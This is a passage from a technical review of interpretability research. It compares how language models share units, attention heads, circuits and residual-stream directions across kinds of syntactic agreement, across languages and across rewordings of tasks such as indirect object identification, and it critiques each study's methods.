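*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compares all three kinds of agreement with many other grammatical phenomena. Each unit in the study is one entry of the residual stream vector after one layer, which is much smaller than an attention head. GPT2-XL has 48 layers and vectors with 1,600 entries, so it has 76,800 units.

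The sentences came from BLiMP, which covers 67 phenomena in 12 categories and has 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. The researchers located the units for each phenomenon in four steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences of every pair and record each unit's activation at the last token.
2. Take the absolute value of each activation, so that only its size counts.
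3. Compare the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with a t-test, which relates the difference in a unit's average activation to how much the activation varies between sentences.
4. Keep the 1% of units with the highest t-values, or 768 units in GPT2-XL.

Neuroscientists use similar comparisons to locate brain regions, for example by contrasting responses to faces with responses to other objects.

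The researchers applied this method to seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. To check its reliability, they split each phenomenon's sentences in half and used each half separately to locate units. The two resulting sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. Two random sets of this size would share 1%. The overlap was also 1% when the researchers located units after randomly labelling grammatical sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

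The method selects units whose activation differs between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences after the model has read the whole sentence, including any error. These may not be the units that determine whether the model writes "is" or "are". Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that grammatical knowledge involves more than detecting errors.

### Overlap between kinds of agreement

Phenomena involving the same kind of agreement shared many units. The average overlap was 69% for determiner-noun agreement, 40% for subject-verb agreement and 23% for anaphor agreement. The highest overlap for any pair of phenomena was 86%, between two versions of determiner-noun agreement that differ in whether the noun or the determiner is changed to create the error. In several of BLiMP's other categories, such as quantifiers, the phenomena overlapped little with each other.

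Phenomena from one kind of agreement also shared, on average, 15% to 23% of their units with phenomena from the other two kinds, compared with 6% to 8% for phenomena unrelated to agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models. They found no general set of grammar units, since no unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

These percentages are shares of one set, so they look higher than the Jaccard indices for other circuits. For two sets of equal size that share a fraction s of their members, the index is s / (2 − s), so an overlap of 15% to 23% gives an index of 0.08 to 0.13. This is well above the chance level of about 0.005, but most units for one kind of agreement are not shared with another.

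Some of the shared units may respond to any change of word, not specifically to grammar. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in each grammatical sentence with another word of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but caused no grammatical error. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13% on average. The researchers take this lower figure as evidence that agreement units mainly respond to syntax. But 13% is close to the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement (15%) and higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena.

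Kryvosheieva and colleagues also repeated the search on the outputs of attention and MLP layers instead of the residual stream. Agreement mostly involved units in MLP outputs, while filler-gap sentences and negative polarity items mostly involved units in attention outputs. They suggest that MLP blocks handle relations between nearby words and attention handles more distant ones. The units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were mostly in the final layers, whereas those for anaphor agreement were split between the first and last layers. The model may therefore process anaphor agreement partly in different layers, even if all three kinds of agreement share some units.

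### What the ablation check establishes

Kumon and Yanaka object that localising units in this way does not show that the units have a direct causal effect. A unit could respond strongly to an agreement error without helping the model prefer the correct sentence.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues did test for a causal effect. They located the units for each phenomenon with half of its sentence pairs, set those units to zero, and measured on the other half how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They compared the result with removing the same number of random units, and also varied the number of units and the way they removed them:

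| Units removed | Replacement | Drop in accuracy, located units | Drop in accuracy, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 1% | zero | 7.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 1% | average activation | 7.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 5% | zero | 15.2 points | 12.7 points |

The located units mattered more than random ones in every version, which partly answers the objection. But the advantage fell from about six points to two when the researchers set units to an average activation instead of zero, and it was also small when they removed 5% of units.

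The effect also varied greatly between models. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek. The average drop across the five models other than Gemma and Mistral was 3.9 points. The phenomena with the most consistent units did not show the largest drops.

The main limitation of this check as evidence for sharing is that the researchers removed all the units located for a phenomenon and tested only that phenomenon. They did not remove just the units common to subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, or remove the units for one kind of agreement and test the other. The check therefore supports a causal role for each phenomenon's units as a group, but not for the units that the kinds of agreement share. Kryvosheieva and colleagues call their analyses "primarily correlational" and say that further interventions are needed to establish the importance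 of the shared units.

### When another word separates subject and verb

An earlier study suggests that even subject-verb agreement may not have a single mechanism. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) compared six sentence structures in several sizes of GPT-2. In one structure, the subject and verb are adjacent ("The athlete confuses"). In others, an adverb ("The kids gently admire") or a phrase containing another noun ("The mother behind the cars approves") separates them.

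The researchers patched one neuron at a time. They gave it the value it would have if the subject changed from singular to plural, or the reverse, and measured the change in the model's preference between the two verb forms:

effect = (ratio after patching / ratio before patching) − 1

The ratio is the wrong form's probability divided by the right form's. For example, if patching a neuron raised the ratio from 0.05 to 0.10, its effect would be 1. The researchers then averaged the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer.

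When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects kept rising towards the last layer. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. In the relative clause of "The friend that the lawyers like", the effects kept rising because "lawyers" is next to "like", even though the sentence as a whole is more complex.

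Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 may have separate mechanisms for agreement when the subject and verb are adjacent and when they are separated. A simpler possible explanation is that the same neurons represent number in both cases, with an extra step when the words are separated. If the subject is the last word before the verb, its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. If another word comes between them, attention has to carry the number forward to that position before the last layer.

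Adverbs between the subject and verb strengthened the model's preference for the correct verb form, while phrases containing another noun weakened it, even when both had the same number of tokens. So the presence of any intervening word seems to determine where in the model the effects occur, while the type of phrase affects how strongly the model prefers the correct form.

The two patterns also appeared in Transformer-XL, another model that processes text from left to right. XLNet, which is trained to predict the words of a sentence in many different orders, showed one pattern for all structures. The researchers suggest that this training prevents it from developing separate mechanisms.

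Finlayson and colleagues also found that more similar sentence structures shared more of their important neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, this overlap matched a linguistic measure of similarity most closely in layer 21 of 24. However, they chose this layer because it gave the best match, so the result may overstate how well the model as a whole follows the linguistic classification.

### A verb circuit that grows to most of the model

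The neuron study did not identify a circuit, and its attempt to analyse attention heads gave no consistent results. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* looked for one among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. It first ranked the heads by path patching and built a circuit for prompts such as "Alice", which should continue with "walks" rather than "walk". It then added heads to this base circuit for each of seven other settings:

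| Setting | Example | Right / wrong word | Heads | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Alice | walks / walk | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Pronoun | She | walks / walk | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Plural | Alice and Bob | walk / walks | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Negation | Alice does not | walk / walks | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Past tense | Alice (past context) | walked / walk | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
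| Opening word | Surprisingly, Alice | walks / walked | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verb | Alice | eats / eat | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All combined | various | various | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The circuit grows from 8% of the heads to 87%. The study suggests that harder sentences require many more components, but much of the growth could come from tense and negation, because several settings add a different task instead of making agreement harder. In the past tense, "walked" is correct whether the subject is Alice or her friends. After "does not", the verb is always "walk". In the setting with an opening word, the model must choose between present and past.

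The plural circuit is the most direct test of number and gives the weakest result. It scores 0.53, barely better than guessing, while the full model scores 0.88. Every base prompt calls for the singular, so a circuit that always preferred "walks" would do well on those prompts and fail on plurals. The base circuit may therefore not perform agreement at all. The study advises scepticism about conclusions from the poorly performing circuits and notes that the search may have missed heads that matter only in combination. The search also covered only attention heads, although Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement mostly involves MLP outputs.

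Five heads (0.4, 0.8, 11.4, 11.6 and 11.7) are part of the circuit in every setting, partly because the method builds each larger circuit starting from the base circuit. Removing them greatly reduced performance, which is stronger evidence that they are important. None of the five belongs to the IOI circuit in the same model, but this is weak evidence that GPT-2 uses separate circuits for agreement and IOI. The IOI circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, so five heads chosen at random would all fall outside it about 36% of the time.

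None of the five is among the four heads whose attention most clearly links verbs to their subjects (2.9, 3.6, 4.3 and 6.0). When Timkey and Linzen forced those four to attend to another noun, the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means the model's later predictions fit the real subject and 0 means they fit the other noun. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, so the difference was not significant on this measure, though it was on a second measure based on all possible next words. The experiment tested words after the verb, as in "The flower by the bed is blooming", so the four heads could still help choose between "is" and "are". But it does show that attention to the subject is a poor guide to which heads matter most.

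### English and Chinese in the same model

Comparing languages separates grammar from vocabulary better than comparing sentences within one language. If a model uses the same parts for a task in English and Chinese, those parts cannot depend on particular English words. *The Same But Different* compared the two languages on IOI, which works almost identically in both, and on the past tense, which English marks on the verb but Chinese does not.

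For IOI, the researchers used BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model that preferred the right name in all the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones. They measured how often each head contributed substantially to the residual stream across 50 prompts in each language. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and a control task, the English past tense. The model's use of its heads was therefore more similar across the two languages than across the two English tasks. The 0.48 correlation is still fairly high, and the researchers suggest that some heads are important for many tasks.

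Path patching then confirmed that most of the heads in the English IOI circuit had the same function in Chinese. For example, the heads that detected the repeated name and those that copied the other name were largely the same in both languages.

The researchers also compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a model of the same size and design trained only on Chinese. Both models follow the main steps of the IOI circuit but differ in a smaller one. GPT-2 has negative name movers, while the Chinese model has a head that lowers the score of the repeated name. This is evidence that the two models learned to do the same job with different components.

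For the past tense, the researchers switched to Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, which handles Chinese better. An English prompt has the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", and the model should answer "walked". In the Chinese version, the verb stays the same.

Heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 copied the verb in both languages, and removing them made the correct verb much less likely in both. Heads 19.4 and 19.5 favoured past-tense words in general, and 19.4 was often active in English but not in Chinese. Removing these two heads had little effect on the rank of the correct English past-tense verb but moved the present-tense form up by 83 places on average. The two heads therefore seem to suppress present-tense forms such as "walk" more than they promote the correct past-tense form, such as "walked".

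The clearest difference between the languages came from the late MLP blocks. Removing them reduced the model's accuracy in choosing the past tense over the present in English from 97% to 47%. The model's top answer was the right verb for 58% of English prompts before the removal and 18% after, while the share for Chinese prompts hardly changed, from 25% to 24%. This is good evidence that the model adds a language-specific step to a partly shared circuit. But the model ranked the right Chinese verb first for only a quarter of prompts even before the removal, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how it normally completes the task in Chinese.

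### Verb forms in 29 languages

English and Chinese are only one pair of languages, and neither has much verb agreement. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (August 2026) examined 29 languages. In 24 of them, including Spanish and Russian, the verb changes with the subject's person or number in the contrasts tested. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish have no such changes, and English has only the "-s" in "she speaks".

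Every prompt was a direct request for a verb form, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". The researchers made pairs of prompts by changing the pronoun and kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token. They also discarded prompts that the model got wrong. They then patched each attention head in six models to map how much each head mattered for each language. To compare two languages in the same model, they correlated the two maps, ignoring the sign of each effect.

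The average correlation among the 24 languages with agreement was 0.59. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which persons or numbers the researchers compared. The standard deviation across individual comparisons was 0.32, so the heads involved were very similar for some pairs of languages but not for others.

That result comes from the normalised patching effect, which requires the two verb forms to differ. Swedish uses "talar" for both "I speak" and "he speaks", so the researchers also measured how much patching raised the score of the correct verb form alone. With this broader measure, languages with agreement were much more similar to each other than to languages without it.

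English is a useful test because its verbs change form in only some contexts. In all six models, the English maps were more like those of languages with agreement when the prompt involved a third-person singular verb than when the verb form stayed the same. Both cases are in English, so the similarity is unlikely to depend only on how closely related the languages are or how much training text each has.

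The researchers then compared heads across languages by measuring the share of each head's attention that went to the pronoun, to the infinitive and to everything else. For heads in the top 20 in both languages, the average similarity was about 0.93. They take this as evidence that the heads have similar functions.

But using three broad categories can make quite different heads look alike, because one of them, "everything else", received around 70% of the attention. The researchers describe the average profiles for languages with and without agreement as clearly different, yet these have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Copying a head's output from a Spanish prompt into an Italian one would better test whether the head carries the same information in both languages.

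The study covers only attention heads, so it would miss any language-specific processing in MLP blocks of the kind found in the English past-tense task. The prompts also resemble entries in a grammar book more than ordinary sentences, so a head could help with conjugation tables without helping with agreement in running text.

### One direction in several languages

The multilingual study by Boguraev and colleagues, also from August 2026, tested whether languages share directions in the residual stream. It covered three constructions in 15 languages, although not every construction exists in every language:

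- **Subject-verb number agreement:** "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are".
- **Pronoun gender agreement:** "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she".
- **Filler-gap extraction:** "I know that she saw" and "I know what she saw".

The researchers used DAS to learn one direction for each construction, language, layer and sentence position, then applied each direction unchanged to the same construction in other languages. For example, they could learn a direction that changes "is" to "are" in English and test whether it changes "è" to "sono" in Italian. They tested four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Two, mGPT and tiny-aya-base, were built to be multilingual, while the two Llama 3.2 models learned other languages from general web text.

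Directions transferred between languages significantly better than in two controls, for all three constructions and at each position tested. One control used the same sentences but with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", as the answers. The other applied each direction to a different construction. A direction for number in English therefore worked better for number in other languages than for pronoun gender or filler-gap sentences.

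That second control also bears on whether all agreement has one mechanism, since it suggests that different directions carry a subject's number and a person's gender. This is compatible with the overlapping units in English, because two directions can involve the same entries of a vector. But "agreement" would then be too broad a label for what a single direction represents.

Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar, as measured by a standard database of grammatical features. This held at all nine positions the researchers analysed. Model size made no significant difference by itself, but at some positions in the two agreement tasks, grammatical similarity mattered slightly more in larger models.

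Shared language family predicted transfer less consistently. Transfer within families was significantly stronger at some positions for the two agreement tasks, but at no position for filler-gap sentences.

In English, more frequent filler-gap constructions tended to be better sources for transfer. The researchers tested whether frequency also mattered across languages in mGPT, measuring it by the number of training documents in each language. They found little support for this in number agreement or filler-gap sentences. Instead, some languages acted as hubs, meaning that directions transferred well both from and to them. The hubs tended to be languages grammatically similar to many others in the study, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85.

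Pronoun gender was an exception, because the amount of training text in a language also correlated (0.72) with how strongly that language acted as a hub. All these correlations are based on only 7 to 13 languages, and the researchers call them suggestive.

The study also cannot isolate grammar as the cause. Boguraev and colleagues found that languages with similar grammar also tend to have more related words and more tokens in common, and they had too little data to separate these factors. Transfer between languages with different scripts also exceeded the controls, so shared tokens cannot fully explain the transfer.

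### How complete the sharing is

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* concludes that models partly reuse the same heads. Boguraev and colleagues go further, concluding that models use shared mechanisms for each construction rather than language-specific ones. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' comparison suggests less sharing than either. In Gemma, English agreement phenomena shared on average only 10% of their units with Russian ones and 2% with Chinese ones.

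The three results use different measures:

| Study | What it compares | Material | Sharing between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | the top 1% of residual stream units | subject-verb number in 90 languages | overlap from 0% (such as Tamil and Breton) to 72% (Serbo-Croatian and Czech) |
| *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* | the importance of every attention head | conjugation prompts in 24 languages with agreement | average correlation of 0.59 |
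| Boguraev and colleagues | the effect of one direction | three constructions in up to 15 languages | transfer above controls throughout |

Much of the disagreement could arise because the studies measure different things. A direction may work in two languages even if the important heads differ. A direction can also be spread across hundreds of units, and rotating it slightly could change which units rank in the top 1% without much affecting how well it transfers. This would explain why these studies report the least sharing for units and the most for directions.

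But the studies also use different standards for calling a mechanism shared. Transfer above a control shows only that the two languages share some of the mechanism, and a correlation of 0.59 between heads would also be far above chance. Transfer weakens as languages become less similar, so the directions are not completely shared either. DAS might exaggerate the sharing if a learned direction works through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

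The results also depend on which languages are compared. The study of heads found the least similarity between languages with agreement and languages without it. Boguraev and colleagues, who studied directions, could not make that comparison for number because they could test number agreement only in languages that have it, which excludes Chinese.

Despite these differences, all three studies find more sharing between languages with similar grammar. Among the 57 of 90 languages with complete grammatical data, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the overlap in subject-verb agreement units rose with syntactic similarity. Their result is not fully independent of that of Boguraev and colleagues, because both studies took their measures of grammatical similarity from the same database.

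The two studies from August 2026 both include Llama-3.2-3B, so researchers could test this explanation by patching heads and training directions in that model on the same sentences and language pairs. If directions transferred well even between languages with weakly correlated heads, the difference between heads and directions would explain the disagreement. If transfer was weak for those pairs, the disagreement would more likely come from the prompts, the languages or the standard for calling a mechanism shared.

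## How wording and information structure change the circuit

The multilingual studies compared one grammatical task across languages. A similar question within English is whether a model uses the same circuit for a task when the wording changes. If rewording alone changes the circuit, low overlap between the circuits for two tasks may reflect differences in wording rather than in the tasks.

### Prompts that repeat both names

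The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI drops the repeated name, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on two formats of this kind:

- **DoubleIO:** after the opening clause about the store comes "Mary was happy", and then a new sentence, "John gave a drink to"
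- **TripleIO:** the same prompt with "Mary sat on a bench" added before the last sentence

The right answer is still "Mary". The logit differences were:

| Prompts | Full model | Original IOI circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On DoubleIO prompts, the model still prefers the right name, with "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". But the original circuit does better than the full model. This is evidence against the circuit as an explanation of the model, because a good explanation should also reproduce the model's weaknesses.

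Nainani and colleagues trace this to how researchers test a circuit in isolation, replacing every connection outside it with an average. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeats receive input only from the second "John", since nothing else repeats in a standard prompt. On a DoubleIO prompt, the test therefore removes the information that "Mary" also occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads then turn attention away from "John" every time. In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

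To explain the full model, the researchers restored the connections from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. This added no heads to the circuit, but it added 10 connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO to the original 110. The added connections make the answer worse and account for the model's lower confidence, because they lead the inhibition heads to turn some attention away from "Mary". The model may still succeed because inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even when nothing is ablated. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first, and previous-token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name comes first. How the model chooses between the two repeated names is still partly unexplained.

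The extended circuits contain all 26 original heads, partly because the researchers built them by adding to the original circuit. This method could not show that an old connection had become unnecessary. Their path patching results are better evidence of reuse, since the same heads had the largest effects and no new name movers were needed. The extended circuits reproduce only 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% for the original circuit on standard prompts.

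### How much overlap to expect after rewording

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* searched for a new circuit for each of 32 wordings of four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which a prompt lists what is in several boxes and asks about one of them. The wordings differed in grammar, in the number of people or things, or in vocabulary.

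The researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the connections in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then ran each circuit on other variants of the same task. A transfer failed if the circuit scored worse than the variant's own circuit by more than they would expect from a different sample of test prompts. The results for 136 pairs of variants were:

| Result | Pairs | Median overlap in connections (Jaccard) |
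|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

Each circuit worked on the other's wording in only 32% of pairs. But counting each direction separately, a circuit worked on another wording in 172 of 272 transfers (63%).

The overlap of 0.54 is only slightly below the 0.58 between two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's prompts, so rewording usually lowered the overlap very little. Random sets of this size would have an overlap of 0.026. If two different tasks had an overlap of 0.55 under this method, that would be no evidence that the model treats them differently.

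The difference in method also explains an apparent conflict with the DoubleIO result. One IOI variant adds "Mary was talking on the phone", so it is almost the same as DoubleIO. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the standard, three-person and added-sentence prompts overlapped by 0.52 to 0.57, whereas Nainani and colleagues report 92% for DoubleIO. They extended an existing circuit, while the newer study searched from scratch each time. The standard circuit scored 0.61 on the added-sentence prompts, slightly above the 0.56 of those prompts' own circuit, which is consistent with reuse.

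Changing the task still had a larger effect than changing the wording. The table compares the lowest faithfulness of any IOI circuit on another IOI wording with the highest faithfulness of the standard IOI circuit on a different task:

| Model | Lowest on another IOI wording | Highest on another task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.50 |

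The margins are narrow, however, and the scores differ between models. A faithfulness of 0.5 on a second task is hard to interpret unless researchers also know how faithful the circuit is on a reworded version of the first task.

### Voice matters less than vocabulary

The IOI variants include a passive, "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given drink by", which should continue with "Mary". This keeps the answer but changes the event, because Mary now gives the drink and John receives it. Even so, the active and passive circuits were almost interchangeable:

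| Model | Active prompts: own circuit | Active prompts: passive circuit | Passive prompts: own circuit | Passive prompts: active circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The active prompts here include both name orders. (A score above 1 means that the circuit's logit difference exceeds the full model's.)

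This result fits the idea that the circuit selects the name that is not repeated. The circuit works about as well when that name belongs to the giver, so it does not seem to depend on finding an indirect object, despite the task's name, indirect object identification (IOI). This evidence gives little reason to expect IOI to share a circuit with other tasks about recipients.

Name order, which already mattered in the original IOI circuit, had a larger effect than voice in GPT-2 small. The circuit for prompts with the correct name first scored 0.52 on prompts with the opposite order, compared with 0.85 for that order's own circuit.

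Changing the vocabulary had the largest effect. When the researchers replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y" but kept the grammar and the event the same, neither circuit worked fully on the other version in any of the three models, and the overlap fell to between 0.30 and 0.39. These three comparisons are among the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred.

Three others came from entity binding and involved only the item's position in a list of eight. In Qwen2.5, circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, but those for the first and last positions overlapped by 0.41. The circuit for the first item scored only 0.27 on prompts about the last item, while the last item's own circuit scored 0.93 on them. Researchers who compare two tasks should therefore match the type of answer word and its position at least as carefully as the grammar.

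### One circuit can hide several mechanisms

Mixing several wordings in one dataset does not solve the problem, because the search can combine different mechanisms into one circuit. The researchers showed this by deliberately mixing two tasks. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.24 on sequence completion, and the sequence circuit had −0.47 on IOI. But a circuit of the same size found from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.63 on each.

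Only 27% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in both the IOI circuit and the sequence circuit, while 39% came from the IOI circuit alone and 32% from the sequence circuit alone. A circuit that performs two tasks well may therefore contain separate parts for each, so good performance on both is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

As a remedy, the researchers propose scoring every connection on each prompt separately, clustering prompts with similar scores, and then finding one circuit per cluster. When they mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred, between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

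Clustering worked less well on subtler differences. Where at least one circuit had transferred, the circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The researchers also set the number of clusters in advance when sorting variants of one task, but that number would be unknown in a new dataset. Clustering can therefore indicate that a dataset mixes very different mechanisms, but it cannot show that a dataset contains only one.

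### The same heads at different strengths

Rewording may also change how strongly a model uses an attention head without changing which heads it uses. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared instructions such as "The capital city of Japan is" with lists of examples such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They looked for heads whose output, converted into words, describes the task, such as "cities" for the capital city task.

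Across 17 simple tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared 73% of these heads on average. The researchers then patched the heads' average outputs from one kind of prompt into a prompt that gave no task, such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. The patching result is better evidence of a shared function than the overlap, because a head counted towards the overlap if just one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of prompts.

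The heads were more active on prompts that the model answered correctly, and amplifying them corrected some of the wrong answers. If the same holds for linguistic tasks, a head could contribute to two wordings but score below the cut-off for one of them, which would make the circuits look different even though both use the head. Comparing the heads' scores as well as the lists of selected heads would help researchers detect this.

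### Separating syntax from information structure

Most ways of presenting an event differently also change the grammar of the sentence. The following sentences all report that John gave Mary a drink:

| Sentence | Change in presentation | Change in syntax |
|---|---|---|
| John gave a drink to Mary. | none (starting point) | none (starting point) |
| Mary was given a drink by John. | Mary is usually the topic | new subject, verb form and word order |
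| It was Mary that John gave a drink to. | Mary is in focus, the rest is already known | extra clause and a gap after "to" |
| Mary, John gave a drink to. | Mary is the topic, often in contrast to others | new word order and a gap after "to" |

If a model used different circuits for the first two sentences, we could not tell whether the new topic or the new grammar caused the difference. The cleft and the fronted topic have the same problem.

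Changing "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" in the opening clause barely changes the grammar, but it may make John more prominent by putting him first. However, IOI heads use the position of a name directly, so an effect of name order does not show that the model represents a topic.

The filler-gap studies offer indirect evidence about information structure. Clefts, questions and fronted topics present information differently, yet the same three heads in Pythia 1B mattered for all three. This suggests that the sharing depends on the gap rather than on how the information is presented. But directions learned from other constructions worked surprisingly poorly on fronted topics, which could be due to either syntax or information structure.

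### Clefts and passives in political statements

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) used a language model to rewrite up to 239 political statements and checked the rewrites by hand. The rewrites were passives, it-clefts ("It is the certificate that organizers should request"), wh-clefts ("What organizers should request is the certificate"), and support verb constructions, which replace "request" with "make a request for" and leave the focus largely unchanged.

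Four models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, answering 30 times per wording. The researchers estimated the typical shift caused by a rewrite from the variance between the average ratings of the original and the rewritten statement:

typical shift = √(2 × variance between wordings)

Their variances give these shifts in points on the scale:

| Rewrite | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
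|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support verb | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Passive | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Wh-cleft | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| It-cleft | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The order is the same in all four models, and the shifts are largest for clefts, which most clearly change the focus. This could be an effect of information structure, but clefts also add a clause and can slightly change the meaning. "It is the certificate that organizers should request" suggests that they should request nothing else, so a careful reader might agree with it less. The rows also cover different sets of statements, because only 194 had a usable passive and 122 a usable support verb construction.

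To find where the shifts arise, Huang and colleagues patched activations from the original statement into the run on the rewritten one. They patched the residual stream after each layer and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, but only at the last token. Patching the residual stream in the middle and late layers restored the original rating best. The pattern was similar across rewrites, and they conclude that the later steps leading to the rating are largely shared.

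That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The model computes its rating from the residual stream at the last token, so copying the whole vector after the final layer must restore the original answer for any rewrite. We would therefore expect a similar pattern in late layers even if different heads had carried the information there. The experiment did not identify individual heads or compare circuits between tasks. It also traced passives and wh-clefts in only one model, Gemma-3-4B, and it-clefts in two, because the rewrites rarely reversed the other models' answers.

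### Animacy in passive sentences

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched for circuits in passive sentences. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with an inanimate cause, such as "storm". The researchers compared the average logit of over 400 nouns for people with that of over 400 inanimate nouns, in GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

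The smallest circuit that EAP-IG found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1, while removing 20 random ones did much less damage. The circuits describe only the cases where the models separated the two sentences correctly, which was 45% to 50% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

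The researchers then tested the circuits on passives from the BLiMP benchmark, such as "Amanda was respected by some", on proper names as answers, and on both changes at once. The circuits' accuracy was:

| Model | New sentences | New answers | Both | Full model on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
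| Qwen 3 4B | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

Changing the words and the answers together made the circuits fail, even though every sentence was passive and every task was about animacy. However, the BLiMP passives all require an animate answer, so a circuit that always prefers one type of word could score close to 1 or close to 0 on them. The accuracies may therefore exaggerate both the successes and the failures. When the researchers searched for a new circuit with proper names as answers, its overlap with the original was about 0.4 to 0.7, so low accuracy on new material does not rule out substantial overlap.

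The study contains no active sentences, so it cannot show whether voice changes the animacy circuit. Earlier behavioural results don't settle this either. In *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023), models matched people's sensitivity to animacy in active sentences with an object but scored lower than people on passives (80% compared with 86%). The paper suggests that differences in the test setup may explain the gap.

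Punzo and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Li, Cong and Francis that is more closely related to information structure. It identified attention heads in GPT-2 small through which animacy affects the choice between an active and a passive sentence, and therefore which participant becomes the subject. This finding is about how the model selects a construction, not whether two tasks share a circuit.

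### A test that changes only the focus

No published study appears to have changed topic or focus while keeping the syntax fixed and compared the resulting circuits, so it is unknown whether information structure affects circuit sharing.

A question placed before the IOI sentence could provide such a test:

- "Mary and John were at the store. Who received something? John gave a drink to"
- "Mary and John were at the store. Who offered something? John gave a drink to"

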